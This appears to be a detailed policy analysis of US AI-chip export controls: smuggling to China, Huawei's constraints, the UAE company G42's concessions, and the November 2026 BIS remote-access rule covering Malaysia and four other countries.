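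Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations covered nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. About half of those came from one case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. The rest of the estimate depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, for which Epoch AI considered values from 10 to 80%.

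The published estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used several of the CNAS assumptions about resellers. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro case became public, so another big indictment could change the estimates again. Trade records offer a separate check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though errors in trade statistics might explain some of it.

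BIS has few means to stop chip smuggling. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million in profit, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress describes smugglers who copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. But smuggled chips are expensive. By October 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier.

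### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

The ban on Nvidia's best chips gave Huawei customers it would have struggled to win otherwise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China within the past year, at least by the chips' stated specifications. The controls on memory and chipmaking tools, however, hold Huawei back by limiting how many chips it can make and how good they are.

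Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output would be equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6%. Huawei's best chip has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

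Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on Huawei's supply of memory, which it considers the main bottleneck. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained from smugglers. Another 750,000 use slower memory instead of HBM. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes the processors on older machines that must expose each silicon wafer several times. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The controls on chipmaking tools have therefore probably done more lasting damage to China's chip supply than the ban on finished chips, which smugglers can get around.

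### Cheaper training and the lag of Chinese models

Chinese developers also learned to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek's engineers did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and scheduled data transfers to make up for the H800's slower links.

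DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so the model mainly exposed a flaw in the first rules, although many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. More efficient training techniques reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, but they don't necessarily close the gap with American developers, who can use the same techniques on more and better hardware.

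In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. It combined many benchmarks into one index and measured how long Chinese models took to match each American model's score. Benchmarks can overstate the ability of a model whose developers trained it to do well on them. They also do not measure how many users a company can serve, which a chip shortage limits most directly.

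Epoch AI estimates that China lags by about four years in chips. Its lag in models is much shorter, partly because Chinese developers have mostly avoided training on Chinese chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 for which CNAS had hardware data, only two were trained on Chinese chips. The controls have probably denied China a great deal of computing power but reduced the quality of its best models considerably less. If frontier models keep needing more computing power, the shortage could hold back the quality of Chinese models more.

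### Rare earths as a counter-threat

China also had leverage over the United States because it supplied materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. On 3 December 2024, a day after the American rules on memory and chipmaking tools, it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials to the United States. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

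China's larger measures concerned rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many other products. The country refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, mainly in response to Trump's tariffs. That October it added five more and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a technique the United States had long used for chips. The October measures came ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, a change that would have affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

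Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China suspended the new rare-earth controls and the United States suspended its ownership rule, both for a year. China had hardly begun to apply the October controls, so it changed American policy mostly by threatening to use them. Its demand was also modest, and both sides made concessions at the same time.

The truce is fragile. In November 2026 China extended its suspensions by only two months, to 10 January 2027 for the rare-earth controls and 27 January for the minerals ban. Its licence requirement for the first seven rare earths it controlled stayed in force throughout (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). China also promised unspecified countermeasures to that month's US chip rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

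### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The United States could not by itself keep chipmaking tools from China, because some of the most important ones come from the Netherlands and Japan. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced chips require. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of such a machine to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

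The October 2022 rules mainly restricted American toolmakers and US citizens working for advanced Chinese chip plants. American firms feared that foreign competitors would take the business they lost, so Washington pressed Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar rules. Both agreed in outline in January 2023. Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment from July, and the Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines from September. Neither government named China in its rules.

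The United States could also restrict Dutch and Japanese exports without those governments' agreement. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, which include most advanced chipmaking tools. When BIS extended the rule to more of these tools in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they already had comparable controls. The exemption gave both governments a good reason to keep those controls, but they also had their own security concerns about China, so it is hard to say how far they gave in to US pressure.

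The delays and gaps weakened the US controls by letting Chinese firms buy machines the rules did not yet cover. Those firms' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340.

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close these gaps. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Senate version. The US government would have 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to persuade allies to match its controls. If that failed, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment itself. Repairs and software updates for machines at designated Chinese plants would need a licence, and the department's policy would be to refuse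 it.

The bill resembles a collective sanction in that it would penalise companies for their government's failure to act. The Dutch government is well placed to comply because it already licenses ASML's most advanced exports. A government that hosts data centres seldom knows as much about what they are doing as the Dutch government knows about those exports. But complying could be expensive for ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. China also adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

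Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner also objected, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). In early December 2026 Congress had still not decided whether to add it to the annual defence bill. If it passes, the Dutch may match the controls to keep some say over ASML's exports, and they may also conclude that they gained little from their earlier cooperation.

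### Whether the controls hardened China's resolve

Critics of the controls can point to a change in what Chinese companies buy. Before 2022, Alibaba or Tencent had little commercial reason to choose a slower Chinese chip with worse software. After the United States banned exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, buying from a domestic supplier was sensible insurance against further bans. Chinese makers of chipmaking tools increased their share of their home market from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein cited in Hindustan Times. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028.

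Beijing committed to building its own chip industry long before the October 2022 rules. In 2014 it published a national chip plan and started a $26.1 billion state investment fund, aiming to lead the world in every part of the supply chain by 2030, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*. A second round of about $29 billion followed in 2019 and a third of about $47 billion in 2024. Earlier US measures against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei may have encouraged the second round. Beijing also kept out Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips after Washington had allowed their sale, which suggests that looser controls would not have weakened its commitment. That commitment does not guarantee China the chipmaking machines it needs, and McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

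Beijing's refusal of the H200 fits both accounts, since four years of controls may have convinced the government not to depend on American chips. The controls probably did little to change its already ambitious goal, but they gave private companies a reason to share it. That effect may outlast the controls, because a company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips has less reason to go back to Nvidia.

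## The United Arab Emirates and its AI company G42

The US government has won more concessions from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) than from China. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, builds data centres, sells cloud computing and develops AI models. In 2023 it used equipment from Huawei and owned shares in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. By the spring of 2024 it had promised to give up both, and since July 2026 it has been able to buy Nvidia's best chips without a US licence. Its chairman belongs to the family that rules Abu Dhabi, so the people who stood to lose access to the chips could also change the company's policy.

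### Who decides in Abu Dhabi

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates with hereditary rulers, who choose the president from among themselves. The president has always been the ruler of Abu Dhabi, the emirate with most of the oil. Citizens elect only half of an advisory council, and the rulers decide which citizens can vote.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the president, is the UAE's national security adviser and chairman of G42, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed company that invests in AI, and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. The council's secretary general, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs Mubadala, a state fund that has invested in G42.

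Tahnoon is part of the president's winning coalition and can also order G42 to comply, so the sender doesn't have to wait for angry voters or lobbying businessmen to influence the government. Because Abu Dhabi's state funds manage well over $1 trillion, G42 had little to fear from lost revenue alone.

The overlap also makes the government's motives harder to study. Researchers have no election results or parliamentary votes to examine, and the family does not discuss its disagreements in public, so most of the evidence is about timing.

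### How G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers

American officials put pressure on G42 before they restricted chip exports to the UAE. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had raised the company's Chinese ties with Tahnoon at the White House that June. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The rule covered the UAE because BIS already listed it as a destination of concern for missile technology.

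The licence requirement covered every buyer in the country. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Microsoft needed a licence to equip a data centre in the UAE, and G42 needed another to import chips from the US company Cerebras.

In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that his company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. The following month the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings, including its ByteDance shares.

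Microsoft announced in April that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board. G42 agreed to run its software on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding security agreement, which they had negotiated with both governments. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaking its promises and enforce them through arbitration in London.

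This arrangement made Microsoft, a private company, responsible for much of the supervision. Microsoft had people at the sites and could see things that an official in Washington could not. It also earned money from G42's growth, which gave it a reason to overlook small breaches. But Microsoft needed US licences for its own shipments to the UAE, so a scandal at G42 could have lost it those licences as well as a customer.

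### Chips for American operators, then for G42

The US government relaxed the restriction in steps, starting with American companies. In late 2024 it let Microsoft ship advanced chips to a Microsoft-run site in the UAE. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have kept G42 at a disadvantage. According to Heim, the rule would have let Microsoft obtain one authorisation for most of the world, while G42 would have needed a new one for each country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

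That same month the two governments agreed on a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 is building the campus's first large part, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI called Stargate UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025). In return, the UAE promised to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

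In November 2025, G42 got its own large approval, for chips equal to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300. Even if each GB300 contains two processors that draw about 2 kilowatts apiece with their supporting equipment, the whole shipment would need only about 140 megawatts, a seventh of Stargate UAE's planned capacity. G42 therefore still needed further approvals for most of the project.

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, its list of close export-control partners (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). This made it easier for approved buyers in the UAE to obtain satellites, some military items and oil equipment. BIS kept the licence requirement for chips, which is unusual for a country on that list, and exempted only government agencies, eight large American companies and their subsidiaries, G42, and G42's cloud business, Core42. Other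 Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence unless BIS exempts them too. In *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs sees this as a departure from the older American practice of trusting a whole state.

The exemption also gives G42 an advantage over local competitors, because a start-up in Dubai that wants advanced chips has to apply for a licence or rent from a company on the list. Together, the countrywide restriction and the exemption act as a private reward for G42, a member of the winning coalition.

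The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed little for the UAE. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the UAE's licence requirement among the new ones, while Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes the rule as preserving the UAE's treatment from July. Legal 500's description is closer to what exporters experience, because BIS had said in July that it would keep enforcing the licence requirement. Approved companies need no licence, and others apply for one under a presumption of approval. But approval does not exempt G42 from the rule's new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

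### Threat, reward or the company's own choice

A licence requirement blurs the difference between a threat and a reward. G42 could buy American chips freely before 2023. Once the requirement ended that freedom, each licence looked like a favour. The US government could then reward G42 by restoring part of its earlier access, while giving up almost nothing itself.

The timing is fairly consistent with G42 responding to a threat. It announced its break with Chinese suppliers within months of the new requirement, and sold its Chinese shares soon after a senior member of Congress raised the possibility of putting it on the Entity List. Being listed would have cut it off from many American goods besides chips. The big rewards came much later. G42 got its own large chip approval almost two years after Xiao's announcement, and licence-free access even later. But G42 may well have acted in the hope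 of such rewards, and it was probably discussing a partnership with Microsoft while it was selling the shares.

Microsoft's money cannot have been decisive. The $1.5 billion was around a thousandth of what Abu Dhabi's state funds manage, and the UAE later pledged more than 900 times as much to the United States. Microsoft's technology and its standing in Washington mattered more to G42. Humain, a Saudi AI company that received the same chip approval in November 2025, had already publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, even though it had received no comparable investment from Microsoft. That also suggests access to chips was a more important reward than the money, though Humain had no long relationship with Huawei to end.

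G42 also had good reasons to prefer American technology. Huawei's chips were slower and scarcer than Nvidia's, and in July 2023, before the October rule, G42 and Cerebras announced a network of supercomputers in the United States. These reasons can explain why G42 would have bought American chips anyway, but not why it sold its ByteDance shares or agreed to remove working Huawei equipment, since neither step made its computers faster.

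An earlier dispute makes it less likely that the UAE was simply turning away from China. In 2021 the United States wanted the UAE to drop Huawei from its 5G mobile networks as part of talks over F-35 fighter jets. The UAE suspended the talks that December, just after ordering 80 fighter jets from France. It cited cost and restrictions on how it could use the F-35s, and its telecom companies continued to work with Huawei. The same leadership gave way two years later, when no one else could supply a good substitute. The comparison is imperfect because replacing a national mobile network is expensive, and because the UAE had no F-35s to lose.

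Records from inside G42 and the negotiations would provide better evidence. If G42's board papers from early 2023 show that it already planned to remove Huawei equipment, the company's own preferences would explain most of its decision. Records of what Sullivan told Tahnoon that June would show whether he made a threat, offered a deal or did both. Comparing G42 with Emirati companies that use Chinese equipment but don't need advanced chips would also help. If they also dropped their Chinese suppliers in 2023 and 2024, chip controls were probably not the reason. If G42 returns to Chinese suppliers after the restrictions end, that would suggest the threat had kept it away, although staying with American ones could just mean that switching back was too expensive.

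On present evidence, the threat of losing chips probably had the largest effect, and the prospect of much better access to them made complying attractive. G42's own preferences also made complying easier. The threat might have failed if the United States had left G42 with nothing to gain by complying, as it did with Iraq.

### Doubts about compliance

Outsiders cannot easily check whether G42 has kept its promises. G42's full security agreement with Microsoft is not public, and NDTV Profit's sources would not describe the conditions attached to the chips G42 received in 2025. According to Khaleej Times, G42 itself developed the compliance system that governs those chips, and the Commerce Department approved it. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but site visits there have the same limits as in China.

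G42 could also keep its promises while its owners kept some of their Chinese interests. According to press reports in 2024, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company overseen by Tahnoon, had taken over the G42 fund that used to invest in China. If Lunate buys Chinese technology shares, Tahnoon still has money in Chinese technology without G42 breaking its word. NDTV Profit reported that some security officials in the Trump administration were still worried about the Gulf states' ties to Beijing when the United States approved the 2025 sale. The UAE's disputed exit from FATF's grey list is another reason for caution.

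Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputes such criticism and has called some of the commentary on the July upgrade inaccurate, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). G42 also had support in Washington before the upgrade. In January 2026 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, appeared with Xiao at Davos and presented G42 as a critical partner, according to a G42 press release (2026).

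The US decision to relax the controls is weak evidence that G42 complied, because the government had other reasons to relax them. In the July rule, BIS cited the UAE's help in the war against Iran and its investments in the United States, as well as its efforts to protect American technology. CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies* also reports that a company linked to Tahnoon owns 49% of a business connected to World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. This does not show that the investment influenced chip policy, but it is another reason not to treat US approval as a substitute for an independent inspection.

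### Why changing suppliers was the easier concession

G42 gave up Chinese equipment and got better equipment in exchange. It could sell the shares it held at close to their market value and replace Huawei's servers one building at a time. The UAE kept its data centres and its plan to become a major AI power. Inspectors could also check that the Huawei servers were gone, because they can recognise one by sight whatever it is computing.

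The company did not have to reduce its AI training. In June 2026 Core42 increased the capacity of its Lake Mariner site in New York State from 18 to 60 megawatts, and said it used its American sites for both "frontier training" and running finished models, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's Core42 more than triples US data centre capacity to 60MW* (2026). It also has sites in France, and G42 plans a supercomputer in India. If a coalition banned some kinds of training in the UAE alone, G42 could try to do that training in one of those countries.

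If the UAE gave up advanced training, it would lose much of what it wanted the chips for. This would also undermine the bargain that worked in 2024, when the United States could reward G42 for leaving Huawei with more Nvidia chips. A sender that wants less training does not want to offer the chips that make it possible. A licence could allow the chips only for running finished models, but most of these chips can also train models, so someone would have to monitor how G42 used them.

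Tahnoon might more readily accept a narrower limit that covered only the very largest training runs, provided that the coalition imposing it also held competitors in the United States and China to it. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that Xiao has described AI services as a possible export business for the UAE. The campus could earn much of that income by running models that other companies had trained, so G42 could keep most of this business under the narrower limit, though it would lose some prestige and independence.

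The United States has since asked G42 to do much more than change suppliers. Under the July rule, the exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or BIS renews its approval. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control experts said they had never seen such a clause and did not know what would satisfy it. Registering a company in Delaware might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale.

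The ruling family may therefore be willing to consider giving up control of its best-known technology company to keep receiving chips, although talks don't commit it to a sale and G42 can still apply for a renewal. A sale would be a far bigger concession than dropping Huawei was. But the data centres would stay in Abu Dhabi, and G42 could continue training models in them under American owners.

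## The US rule of November 2026 on Malaysia and four other hosts

While G42 was removing its Huawei servers, Chinese companies were renting American chips that they could not lawfully buy. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a US licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a data centre outside China. BIS confirmed in 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the chips, install them in Johor and rent them to Alibaba or ByteDance over the internet.

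Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips in these years, according to the National Law Review (2026). Chinese demand explains only part of this, because American cloud companies also built large data centres in the region. Still, ChinaTalk's median estimate implies that chips rented abroad supplied more than a third of Chinese companies' computing power.

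Renting is harder for a host to notice than smuggling, because nothing passes through customs when a company in Hangzhou logs in to a server in Johor. Investigators may also find both at the same firm. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia. US authorities are looking into whether it helped Chinese customers get around export controls, which the company denies, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

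### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to limit chip exports to most of the world through the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries faced no limit. BIS would normally refuse exports to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country, including all five in the 2026 rule, got a default allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027 and could get up to twice that by making security commitments to the US government.

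An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the default allowance equalled about 49,900 H100s. A single data centre of around 70 megawatts could have used it up. Each recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. Large cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could apply for a general authorisation to build abroad. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that these companies had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. They could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

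Nvidia complained that the limits would drive customers to foreign competitors. The European Commission also objected, because only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list of allies. A country could be in the middle group without having let anyone misuse a chip, and it faced the same cap whether its data centres served local hospitals or Chinese AI companies. The rule was therefore a fairly pure example of denial. It would have limited the number of chips available to rent in Malaysia without requiring the Malaysian government to change anything.

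The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration argued that the rule was too burdensome for companies and would damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. BIS announced the decision in a press release, and the law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked Congress's audit office to examine whether that was a proper way to drop a rule. BIS never enforced the original rule and took 18 months to publish the replacement it had promised. Meanwhile, companies kept building data centres in Southeast Asia without a cap on chips or a clear rule about renting them out.

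### A worldwide control on renting

BIS announced the replacement on 15 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency is still collecting comments, in this case until mid-January 2027. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It contains a worldwide control on renting and a separate licence requirement for five countries.

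The renting control applies to all data centres outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The restricted countries are Macau and the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS looks at where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it treats Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary as Chinese.

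Exporters can't avoid the control by not asking questions. According to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS expects them to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless the exporter clears up the doubt before shipping. The control also covers indirect access, such as a Thai company renting chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

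An operator may need a licence even if it bought its chips lawfully years ago. If it starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies, BIS counts this as a new transfer. Operators already renting above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports to them. The 90 days apply only to these existing arrangements, although The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* described them as a delay before the whole rule starts.

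The rule still allows some renting. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a person sees. That could help ByteDance, since recommending videos is a large part of its business. However, the operator has to report the arrangement to BIS, and a chip used to rank videos can be switched to training a language model on the same day. The National Law Review points out that the rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company could therefore still rent from a data centre in Texas, where American investigators could get the records more easily.

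### The licence requirement for five countries

Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS says the risk of diversion is higher than normal in these countries. It reviews each application individually, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. The US Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

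Recipients headquartered in the United States, or owned by a company that is, do not need this licence. Instead, the exporter must send BIS a monthly report on the buyer, its ultimate parent, the destination and the number of chips, according to a second article in the National Law Review (2026). The exemption makes the penalty much milder for a host whose largest data centres belong to Microsoft or Google. It does not apply to the control on renting, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs permission to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

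Local companies have a better reason to complain. A Singaporean operator may need months of paperwork to get chips that an American competitor in the same building can simply order. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers from the five countries to have advanced processors made at foreign factories. A small Malaysian design company that has never dealt with a data centre could therefore need BIS approval because of what other companies in Malaysia did, which is typical of collective sanctions.

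The harshest penalties are still only threats. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists possible consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export-control status. Import restrictions could affect businesses far removed from AI. A Malaysian maker of rubber gloves, for example, could lose its American customers. A host can't easily tell what it must do to avoid these penalties, because "effective" export controls and good coordination with BIS could mean almost anything from a new form to several hundred inspectors. FATF's action plans, by contrast, are specific.

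### How many chips exceed the threshold

Only 757 H100s fit under the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. They total 11,984,824 TPP, and one more brings the total to 12,000,656. The National Law Review made the same calculation for newer hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
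| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

With cooling and other equipment, 758 H100s would draw about 1 megawatt, a small share of the power a modern data centre uses. The limit is also less than half of what a single recipient could have imported each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule.

A Chinese company could still do useful work below the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 training run took about two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, and would have taken about five months on 757 of them. But V3 dates from 2024, and a company training a much larger model today could not wait that long.

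Companies might try to stay below the limit by splitting their work among many data centres. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres that operate as a single pool, so this would not work for a large training run spread over several sites. It might work for separate jobs, such as answering users' questions, if the sites were not connected to one another. Replacing the 1.03 million H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate would take about 1,360 sites with 757 H100s each. Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects, which at that size could provide less than a tenth of the total. If operators obey the rule and BIS refuses most licences, splitting the work can preserve only a small part of the computing power that Chinese companies rent today.

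### Whether BIS can regulate a rental

US export law clearly lets BIS control a chip that leaves the country and, to some extent, what happens to it afterwards. It is less clear that BIS can control a service that a Malaysian company sells to a Chinese one. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access. WilmerHale finds it notable that BIS now claims this authority although Congress has not passed the bill.

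BIS relies on the idea that a change of use is a transfer. When an operator that served Malaysian banks starts serving Alibaba, the end use of its chips changes even though they stay in the same racks. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, because attaching conditions to exports is ordinary practice. It is weaker for operators that served Chinese customers before the rule and have changed nothing since. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these operators would break by continuing without a licence.

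BIS also maintains that the older rule has, since 2023, required a licence when a Chinese company remotely rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The requirement will surprise many operators in Southeast Asia, because BIS had not stated it clearly before and its general guidance on cloud services suggested the opposite.

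A company would have trouble challenging the rule in court. BIS takes its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export controls from most of the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. Even if the rule is legally doubtful, an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next chips has a practical reason to obey, because BIS can block the sale. The doubt matters more for an operator that already has all the chips it wants. It also makes the rule easier for a later administration to drop, which Chinese customers and the operators they rent from may take into account.

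### What Malaysia has promised and what it has done

Malaysia began acting before the rule existed. On 4 July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later, Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, required permits for all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips. MITI's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), is dated 14 July 2025, and Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* (2025) gives the same date, although The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) places this step in July 2026.

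The timing suggests that the reported threat contributed to the permit rule, though Malaysia was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs that month. If so, Malaysia conceded something before any sanction began, as Drezner's argument would predict. The US still imposed the licence requirement on Malaysia 16 months later.

| Date | Malaysia's response | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
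| 14 July 2025 | Permits for exporting and transshipping US AI chips | In force |
| 12 November 2026 | Data centres to disclose their chip imports and electricity use | Promised |
| 18 November 2026 | Trade minister tells operators to follow US rules or not operate in Malaysia | Public warning, no new law |
| 24 November 2026 | Disclosure limited to chips under US export controls | Data collection not complete |
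| 25 November 2026 | Second finance minister says Malaysia will comply | Promised |
| 1 December 2026 | Trade minister asks the United States for a list of chip importers | Requested |

The disclosure plan came three days before the US announcement, so the rule cannot have caused it. Malaysia was already under pressure over Megaspeed, whose Malaysian subsidiary it was investigating, and officials may have expected new restrictions. A data centre bill should go to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. Reporting the number of chips at a site would help officials notice if some disappeared, but would not show who was renting the rest. The ministry says it is also gathering information about customers, especially those in China, but as of 24 November it had none from operators.

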